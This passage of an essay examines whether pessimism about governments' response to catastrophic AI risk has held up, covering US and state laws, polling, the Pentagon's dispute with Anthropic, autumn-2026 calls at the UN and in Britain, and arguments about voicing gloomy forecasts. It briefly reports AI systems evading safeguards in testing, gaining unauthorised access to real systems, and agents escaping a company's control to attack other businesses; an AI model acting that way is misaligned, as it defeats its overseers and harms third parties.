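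The fight over pre-emption supports neither side yet. The state laws have survived longer than their opponents wanted, but Congress could still replace them with a weaker or much stronger federal law. A law that let the government block models would be the first American law to meet the test for refuting Byrnes, if the government used that power.

### What the public wants

Byrnes's reasoning depends partly on voters liking technological progress. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but that poll dates from May 2023 and was about a different question, whether AI posed risks to humanity (61% thought it did). In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human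 extinction. About 60% supported the six-month pause.

An advocacy group commissioned the most striking of these polls, and it is easy to tell a pollster that a dangerous product should be safe. People might answer differently if the question mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead, and few of them vote based on this issue. But several polls by different organisations found widespread worry, which is a reason to expect a lot of the public, though not of the politicians who have yet to act on that worry. In 2022, Grace had the impression from talking to strangers and taxi drivers that ordinary people were easier to persuade than intellectuals. That impression looks more accurate than the belief that ordinary people could not be persuaded.

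### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most discouraging episode for advocates began when Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calls weak and full of loopholes.

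The courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government made two parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported. The September ruling still stood as of mid-November.

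This supports low expectations of the current American administration. It used a power intended for untrustworthy suppliers against a company that wanted limits on how its models were used, and another supplier was ready to take the work. The California ruling somewhat supports a higher opinion of the courts. But the dispute was about what a military may do with existing models, so it is only indirect evidence of how the government would respond to signs that superintelligence was close.

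### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, just before world leaders gathered at the United Nations, some of them published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of Finland posted the text. The published list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. News reports described it as a call from 21 or 22 countries. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore.

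The signatories point out that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

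An institution with those powers would be close to what many safety advocates want. But the leaders asked other states only to explore it, and neither the United States nor China had signed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raises doubt about whether global rules can work without the United States and China.

Both countries explained their positions at the UN Security Council two days later. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked governments to set safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a technological clique and urged them to promote open-source models. Promoting such models would be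 hard to reconcile with strict control, since a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He had just received the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) from the institute's two directors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work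 on more powerful systems.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
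- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British law that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

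Both initiatives give reason to expect strong statements from leaders. In 2022 few people would have predicted that a British prime minister would put loss of control over AI at the top of the G20's agenda. But the initiatives don't yet show what leaders will do. The G20 includes the United States and China and normally decides by consensus, so either country could block a compact or weaken it to a statement as loose as the Bletchley Declaration.

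### How the predictions fared

Byrnes's main prediction has held so far. The new laws may delay a model slightly while its developer tests it and writes reports, but none seems to have slowed AGI research noticeably. When developers have slowed down, as Anthropic did in November 2026, they did so voluntarily. But Byrnes appears to have been partly wrong about the reason. Not all voters like AI progress, and the main resistance has come from companies, investors and an administration that wants to beat China. Governments can change faster than a society's attitude to science, so the prediction may be less secure than its success suggests.

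His second prediction looks mostly wrong. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the extinction statement, and Roussel and colleagues cite survey figures in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a comparably severe disaster. Some prominent researchers treat safety advocates as cranks, but the profession as a whole has not turned against them. The advocates' most powerful enemies are in politics and venture capital. The belief that professors and the public could not be persuaded is even more clearly wrong.

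The optimistic respondent in 2021 was right that the leading companies would have some process for handling the danger. But the review of their safety frameworks found many of these processes vague, and the British institute doubts that existing methods will work on stronger systems. Altman and Amodei have told the Security Council that governments must set safeguards. The pessimistic answer, that the companies' processes would not be enough, looks right so far.

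Grace's guess about company leaders looked wrong for more than three years. By May 2023 the heads of three leading companies had publicly endorsed the view that AI might cause extinction, and they kept racing, though signing a one-sentence statement may be a poor test of whether someone is convinced. Amodei's recent delays may be the start of the slowdown Grace imagined, but they are short and came only after AI systems had caused serious incidents.

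Nobody can yet say whether government intervention has done more good than harm. The disclosure laws have probably helped a little, but the Pentagon's behaviour supports the respondent's worry about military competition.

Small successes are stronger evidence against pessimism than the lack of a treaty is for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2022 a pessimist gave a 20% chance that some major jurisdiction would pass a binding law on catastrophic AI risk by the end of 2026, and an optimist gave 80%. Such a law did pass, which favours the optimist by four to one. Suppose also that the pessimist was 99% sure there would be no treaty limiting advanced AI by then, and the optimist was 90% sure. There is no treaty, but this favours the pessimist by only 1.1 to one, because both expected it. If the two results are independent, together they favour the optimist by about 3.6 to one.

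That score measures how well pessimists judged governments in general. It does not show that governments will do enough to prevent a catastrophe, and a pessimist can reasonably reply that only the treaty matters. But a pessimist who says this should have predicted in 2022 that governments would pass laws, hold summits and fund institutes, and that none of it would be adequate. Many predicted instead that politicians would not listen.

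The respondent in 2021 suggested a harder test, which nobody seems to have passed. When asked what would change their mind, they said they wanted a theory of how societies respond to problems that could explain ordinary cases as well as famous ones. A theory built on the failures of the Covid-19 pandemic should also account for seat-belt laws, property taxes and the fact that governments barely regulate knives. Without such a theory, both sides can choose the examples that suit them.

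### Who caused the successes and failures?

Advocates can claim the most credit for the events of 2023. A few small organisations wrote the open letter and the extinction statement, and Britain announced its summit about a week after the statement. There were other causes too. ChatGPT had already alarmed politicians, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, before the extinction statement. But the summit's focus on catastrophic risk closely matched what advocates had been saying.

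The institute that followed is the best evidence that such work can have lasting effects. Three years later, its directors could warn a prime minister of the danger with the authority of officials who test the models themselves. If every advocate had stayed out of policy in 2023, Britain might have set up a body concerned mainly with bias or economic growth, and Burnham might have had nobody in government to send him that letter.

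Advocates also helped with the American state laws. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, and Encode, an AI advocacy group founded by young people, supported that bill and its successor. The causes of Europe's AI Act are more mixed. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before most politicians had heard of superintelligence, mainly to address consumer safety and fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that later pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose models.

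Republican governors, state attorneys general, musicians' representatives and campaigners for children's safety all helped defeat the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. AI safety advocates were a small part of that coalition, and the ban might well have failed without them. This bears on the charge that pessimism is self-fulfilling, because it shows that other people may protect an institution even when AI safety specialists don't get involved.

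Failures that resulted from advocates' absence are much harder to find. Advocates helped write SB 1047 and campaigned hard for it, but it still failed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several prominent Democrats. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. More hopeful advocates might have raised more money or found better arguments, but they would have faced the same opponents.

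The reversals of 2025 followed the 2024 presidential election. Advocates' opinions of governments did not change who won, and Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel Biden's order. Advocates could perhaps have made the policy harder to reverse by getting a law passed instead of an executive order, or by winning more Republican support. Both would have taken years of earlier work, so advocates' late entry into politics may have left the policy easier to reverse. However, the divided Congress of 2023 passed few ambitious laws on any subject.

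Their absence is most likely to have done damage in verification. Three years after Bletchley, leaders are still asking whether to explore an institution that could check compliance, and a larger group of specialists might have given them a tested design. But better inspection methods would not have removed Kratsios's objection, because he objected to new global governance as such, not to a lack of ways to verify it. The lack of a design will become an obstacle only if Washington changes its mind.

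### Did the warnings make governments want AI?

Some critics think advocates' work did harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues that by warning that AGI was imminent, advocates gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. In his view, the Pentagon turned on Anthropic partly because it had heard for years that whoever controlled such systems would control the future. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that these advocates expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and made no allowance for bad faith, impulsiveness or petty rivalry.

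If this is right, the advocates were too optimistic about institutions. They trusted governments to treat "this is dangerously powerful" as a reason for caution, while some people had avoided officials because they feared the opposite reaction. The danger may be greatest when a government believes that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would be dangerous, because that government has the most reason to race to build it. A government that knows nothing of superintelligence will not race, and one that expects to lose control of it has a strong reason to stop.

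Marcus also thinks the warnings were false, because language models were too unreliable to become AGI soon. That part of the essay has held up poorly, now that AI agents have escaped a company's control and attacked other businesses. But the argument about governments does not depend on it, because true warnings can tempt a government as much as false ones.

Some pessimists also fear that governments will restrict everyone except themselves and their suppliers. The usual precedent is nuclear technology, where states regulated civilian reactors strictly while building thousands of warheads. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a fictional regulator meant to prevent extinction. The regulator approves large computing runs for leading AI companies and for the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, but turns down a team that wants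 to study how models work. One character guesses that officials see the big firms as national assets and wrote the rules to fit their usual requests. The United States has no licensing system of this kind, so the forecast is untested, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it easier to believe.

Other causes can explain much of what Marcus describes. AI companies had their own reasons to tell officials that the technology was vital, and far more money to spend on it. The Pentagon also had an ordinary reason to want Claude, which was already useful for its work. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

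Governments that heard the same warnings have also behaved differently. Britain held a summit and set up an institute, and Biden asked for test results. The Trump administration described AI as a race and rejected global rules. If warnings reliably made states want AI for themselves, Britain should have reacted much as the United States did, although it has less chance of winning a race and so less temptation to join one. Comparing Biden with Trump avoids that problem, because both led the country with the best chance of winning. The warnings may have strengthened a desire for supremacy in people who already had it, but US policy changed when Trump replaced Biden.

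## Should strategists act on their pessimism, and should they voice it?

Believing that governments will probably fail doesn't determine what a strategist should work on or tell other people. An advocate who gives a treaty a 5% chance could spend ten years on it or none, and could keep the estimate private, publish it, or explain what would raise it. Critics of pessimism often attack the estimate, the choice of work and the public statement together, as if anyone who reports low odds had given up.

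### Long odds and priorities

A person choosing between two plans should compare how much their own work would add to each, which can be very different from how likely each is to succeed. Suppose a year's work would raise a treaty's chance of success from 5% to 7%, or another plan's from 60% to 61%, and the two plans would prevent separate, equally bad disasters. The treaty work is worth twice as much, even though the treaty will probably fail either way.

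The answer changes if either plan alone would prevent the same disaster, because work on the treaty then matters only if the other plan fails. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of safety starts at 62%. The treaty work raises it to 62.8% and the other work raises it to just under 63%, so the other work is slightly better. But if the other plan had only a 10% chance, which a year's work would raise to 11%, the treaty work would be worth almost twice as much as the other work. Despair about alignment can therefore lead people to work on policy, as it did at MIRI.

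A plan's long odds are still some evidence against prioritizing it, because an unlikely plan is often hard to improve. In his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where effort changes the outcome most. If a year's work multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, it raises a 60% chance to 69% but a 5% chance only to about 7%. An advocate who prefers the 5% plan therefore needs a reason to think their work would improve its odds by an unusually large factor. One possible reason is a shortage of people working on it, since the first person to design an inspection scheme probably adds more than the thousandth to join a popular research field.

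Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made a similar point to a commenter who took Yudkowsky to believe that humanity was almost certainly doomed whatever it did, which would make extra effort useless. Bensinger replied that humanity was almost certainly doomed but could still save itself with a massive effort. He said Yudkowsky does not expect governments to do what is needed but thinks people should try desperately to make them do it, because no other plan offers much more hope. Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky would want capable people to pursue several unlikely plans at once, to raise the chance that at least one would work.

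Yudkowsky himself has not given up. In September 2026, he and his colleagues marked their book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and appealing for "all hands on deck". But his case shows that pessimism can reduce effort even in someone who argues well against giving up. In the 2022 post he said that he had burned himself out to some degree and was now trying a little less hard, since he could be kind to himself if the world was ending anyway.

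### Faith that helps to create a fact

If low expectations discourage people, they might do better to believe something more hopeful than the evidence supports. The philosopher William James defends a limited right to do this in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture that the University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* dates to 1896. The same source describes an example that James's opponent, the mathematician W. K. Clifford, used against such beliefs. A shipowner believes without sufficient evidence that his ship is seaworthy, and it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford blames the owner for their deaths and concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

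James agrees with Clifford about most questions. He lets people decide by faith only when the evidence can't settle the question, both answers seem really possible, and they have to make a choice that matters. This mostly excludes questions about physical nature, such as whether the shipowner's hull was sound, where the facts "are what they are quite independently of us" and confidence can't change them.

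Other facts depend on what people expect of each other. If you assume that a new acquaintance likes you and treat them warmly, they often come to like you, but if you wait coldly for proof, they probably won't. James thinks that governments, armies and colleges exist because each member does their duty, trusting that the others will do theirs. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone else helps. If each passenger believed that the others would fight back too, they would all fight back, and nobody would try to rob trains. James says that when faith in a fact can help to create it, only "an insane logic" would forbid that faith.

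The passengers are in a trust dilemma, so if they all expect the others to stay seated, or all expect them to stand, they will be right. Records of earlier robberies might show that passengers nearly always stayed in their seats. But if they stayed because each was afraid of standing alone, the records are weak evidence about whether they could have stood together. When more than one outcome is stable, people may be unable to tell from the evidence which to expect until they have started to act.

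One objection to adopting optimism for its good effects is that it will also have bad ones. *Little Echo*, an essay about fighting on against poor odds, quotes Yudkowsky's maxim: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." Yudkowsky adds that anyone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan. A passenger in a hijacking who has convinced himself that others will join him may stand up alone and get shot. An advocate who is sure that a treaty will pass may prepare no fallback, turn down a weaker agreement and miss the signs that talks are failing.

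People who make one of the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky's 2022 post warns against usually go on to make more, without keeping count. Three independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being right will all be right less than 3% of the time. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a safer attitude, taken from card games. An "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A good player plays the hand so that the card will win if it comes, while remembering that it probably won't.

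James's argument also gives outsiders less reason for faith than it might seem to, because it is about the trust of "those immediately concerned". One passenger's faith achieves little unless others share it, and the faith of someone watching from the platform achieves nothing. In an AI treaty, the people immediately concerned are mainly ministers, officials and company leaders, so a campaigner will usually do more by giving them grounds to trust each other than by becoming more confident personally.

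Enforcement also holds institutions together, though James implies that only trust does. Armies punish deserters, and many governments take income tax out of wages before anyone can decide not to pay. An armed guard on the train would have helped even passengers who had no faith in each other. Similarly, a treaty with good inspections needs less trust than one without them. Whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre is a factual question, like whether the ship's hull was sound, and the answer doesn't depend on how much governments trust each other.

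### Commitment without false confidence

People may not need to exaggerate a project's chances to commit to it. In *Believing In*, Salamon distinguishes predicting that something will succeed from "believing in" it. A prediction is like a bet that doesn't affect the outcome, while believing in a project is more like backing it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, because the backer contributes resources that help make it happen. An advocate can therefore give a treaty a 10% chance and still believe in it, by publicly promising to work on it for three years. That promise gives potential allies truthful encouragement, because it shows them that they would not be working alone.

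Salamon proposes distinguishing this kind of leadership from deception by asking whether a statement would still persuade people who could see how the speaker arrived at it. "I am giving this treaty three years" passes this test, but "This treaty is certain to pass" fails if the speaker privately puts its chances at 10%. Separating effort from expectation takes practice, and Salamon needed about 20 hours of difficult games to learn to try fully to win while expecting to lose. She sees no reason in principle why teams could not do the same, but doesn't know how well it works for them.

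A comment on *Little Echo* explains why a team might prefer to exaggerate its chances. Some friends each think starting a band is worth the effort if it has at least a 50% chance of success. They all privately put the chance at 70% if everyone stays, and near zero if anyone leaves. Suppose the band has four members, each with a 10% chance of losing heart and leaving. The chance of success is then about 46%, so they should not start. But if they all declare that they are certain to succeed, they will be embarrassed to leave. If that halves each member's chance of leaving, the band's chance of success rises to about 57%.

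The commenter also saw risks in this. Every member might think the band was hopeless but keep quiet for fear of betraying the others. Outsiders might believe the boasts and invest in the band. In AI policy, officials might likewise rely on a treaty that its own supporters privately expected to fail.

Another participant pointed to assurance contracts, in which each person makes a promise that binds them only if enough others make it too. Kickstarter works this way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its target. Many treaties do too. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. A government can sign on these terms while doubting that the others will, because it loses little if they don't. But a demanding threshold lets any necessary member block the agreement. The 1996 treaty banning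 all nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and has never taken effect because several of them haven't.

### Should experts say how gloomy they are?

Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky began his 2022 post by calling it obvious that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". This is a forecast about both a technical problem and how hard people will try to solve it, and some of those people were reading the post.

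Häggström at first thought that Yudkowsky should have shown more humility, because many researchers admired him as the founder of their field and hearing that he saw little chance of success might demoralise them. A chart that Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published in June 2023 changed Häggström's mind. The chart shows how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. Olah argued that nobody knows where alignment lies on the scale, so people should spread their belief across it. He also thought it important to narrow the range, because different levels of difficulty call for different kinds of work.

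Häggström concluded that an expert who hides a grim judgment distorts everyone else's estimate. If Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is, but had gone along with the more common view that it is easier, a developer might release an AI that looked safe in the laboratory but wasn't. Häggström still finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks the best an expert can do is report their own judgment honestly.

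This argument works better for alignment than for agreement, because a public forecast about governments also affects what listeners expect of each other. If a respected expert gives a treaty a 5% chance, possible supporters lower their own estimates and know that the others have heard the same forecast. Someone who would have joined a campaign of fifty people may stay away if they now expect only five to join. If the fifty had only private doubts, they might all have joined, because none of them would have known about the others' doubts. Even a completely honest forecast can therefore lead them all to give up.

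How often this happens depends on how much people defer to the expert. One reader of the 2022 post wrote that they believed whatever Yudkowsky and MIRI thought most likely. Such readers may also mistake one person's view for a consensus. The post's title, partly an April Fool's joke, presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. But when Bensinger surveyed researchers the year before, the five respondents from MIRI gave estimates from 66% to 98% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The experiments on corruption and climate messages suggest that discouraging statements can change behaviour, but they do not measure what happens when a leading expert addresses colleagues.

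Silence also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky argues in the same post that if good people lie to keep others calm, nobody will believe them when a real chance appears. Keeping quiet is less serious than lying, but an official who learns that an adviser privately gave a recommended policy a 5% chance of success may trust the adviser's next recommendation less.

People can also correct a pessimist who speaks up. In 2021 Richard Ngo proposed comparing possible responses to AI with past efforts, such as the Apollo programme and the two world wars. Yudkowsky answered that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that the world would not come close to that. He later became somewhat less pessimistic because the researcher Carl Shulman argued that all advanced chips depend on one supply chain, which relies on a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, for the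 machines that print their circuits. Yudkowsky thought this might make it possible to control AI chips with only as much cooperation as in the First World War. That would still be a lot of cooperation, but he had stated his original view specifically enough that a fact about chip manufacturing could change it.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a strong enough argument for a coming catastrophe would probably make people act to avert it. A convincing forecast that superintelligence will be deadly therefore tends to make that outcome less likely, while a convincing forecast that nobody, including governments, will prevent it tends to make it more likely. An advocate who makes both claims gives listeners a reason to act but also tells them that acting is pointless.

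### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Experts can avoid some of this damage by saying what their forecast depends on. For example, an expert could say, "This treaty has a 10% chance if nobody tries and a 30% chance if these three states do." That is as candid as giving a flat 10%, and listeners also learn what they could change.

Yudkowsky wants people to say how likely an AI catastrophe is given particular actions. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports his complaint about asking people for their "p(doom)", a single figure for the chance of such a catastrophe. He says that these figures work like star signs and that people with the same number may have completely different views. One person might say 50% because they think alignment is nearly impossible but governments may well ban superintelligence, and another because they think alignment is manageable but companies are careless. He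 suggests asking people what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction.

The post recommends at least separating the danger of building superintelligence soon with present methods from the overall danger, which also depends on how competently humanity responds. MIRI's *The Problem* forecasts extinction if superintelligence is built soon with present methods, but it also claims that aggressive enough policy could avert the catastrophe.

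Commenters found problems with both suggestions. Yudkowsky's question does not specify who would carry out the policy. It might be the United Nations, American regulators or the heads of the leading companies. The question also leaves unclear whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10% or to almost nothing. Another commenter expected people to quote a figure for present methods as if it were a forecast of what will happen. A newspaper could similarly misrepresent a treaty forecast by reporting its 10% figure and leaving out its 30% figure.

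Believing a conditional forecast does not change the probabilities it gives, provided the listener controls the condition and the forecaster has described it precisely. Suppose a foundation learns that a treaty has a 10% chance if nobody designs an inspection system, and a 14% chance if the foundation pays a specified team to design and test one. The foundation's optimism does not change either figure, so it only has to decide whether the four extra percentage points are worth the money.

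The feedback returns when several parties have to act together. Take the treaty with a 30% chance if all three states try, and assume its chance stays at 10% if even one does not. A government that gives each of the other two an independent 60% chance of trying would expect a 36% chance of being joined by both, so trying would raise the treaty's chance from 10% to 17.2%. If it puts each at 20%, trying would raise the treaty's chance only to 10.8%, and it might reasonably decide not to bother. The decision depends on what the government expects of the others, even though its forecast for the treaty if all three try is the same in both cases.

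A vague condition causes a similar problem. Governments that expect to fail may "try" by sending junior officials with no authority to compromise, in which case the 30% will be too high. A forecaster can reduce this problem by specifying what the effort involves, for example that each state sends a minister and opens two data centres to trial inspections.

The hardest case is a treaty that needs a minimum number of committed governments. In the earlier example, a forecast of either an 80% or a 5% chance of success would be accurate if everyone believed it, so an expert who publishes only one of these figures helps make it accurate. It is more accurate to publish both and say that the treaty will probably work if governments expect it to and will almost certainly fail if they don't. That won't make any government confident, but it gives a minister a reason to seek public commitments from the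 other governments before asking for another draft.
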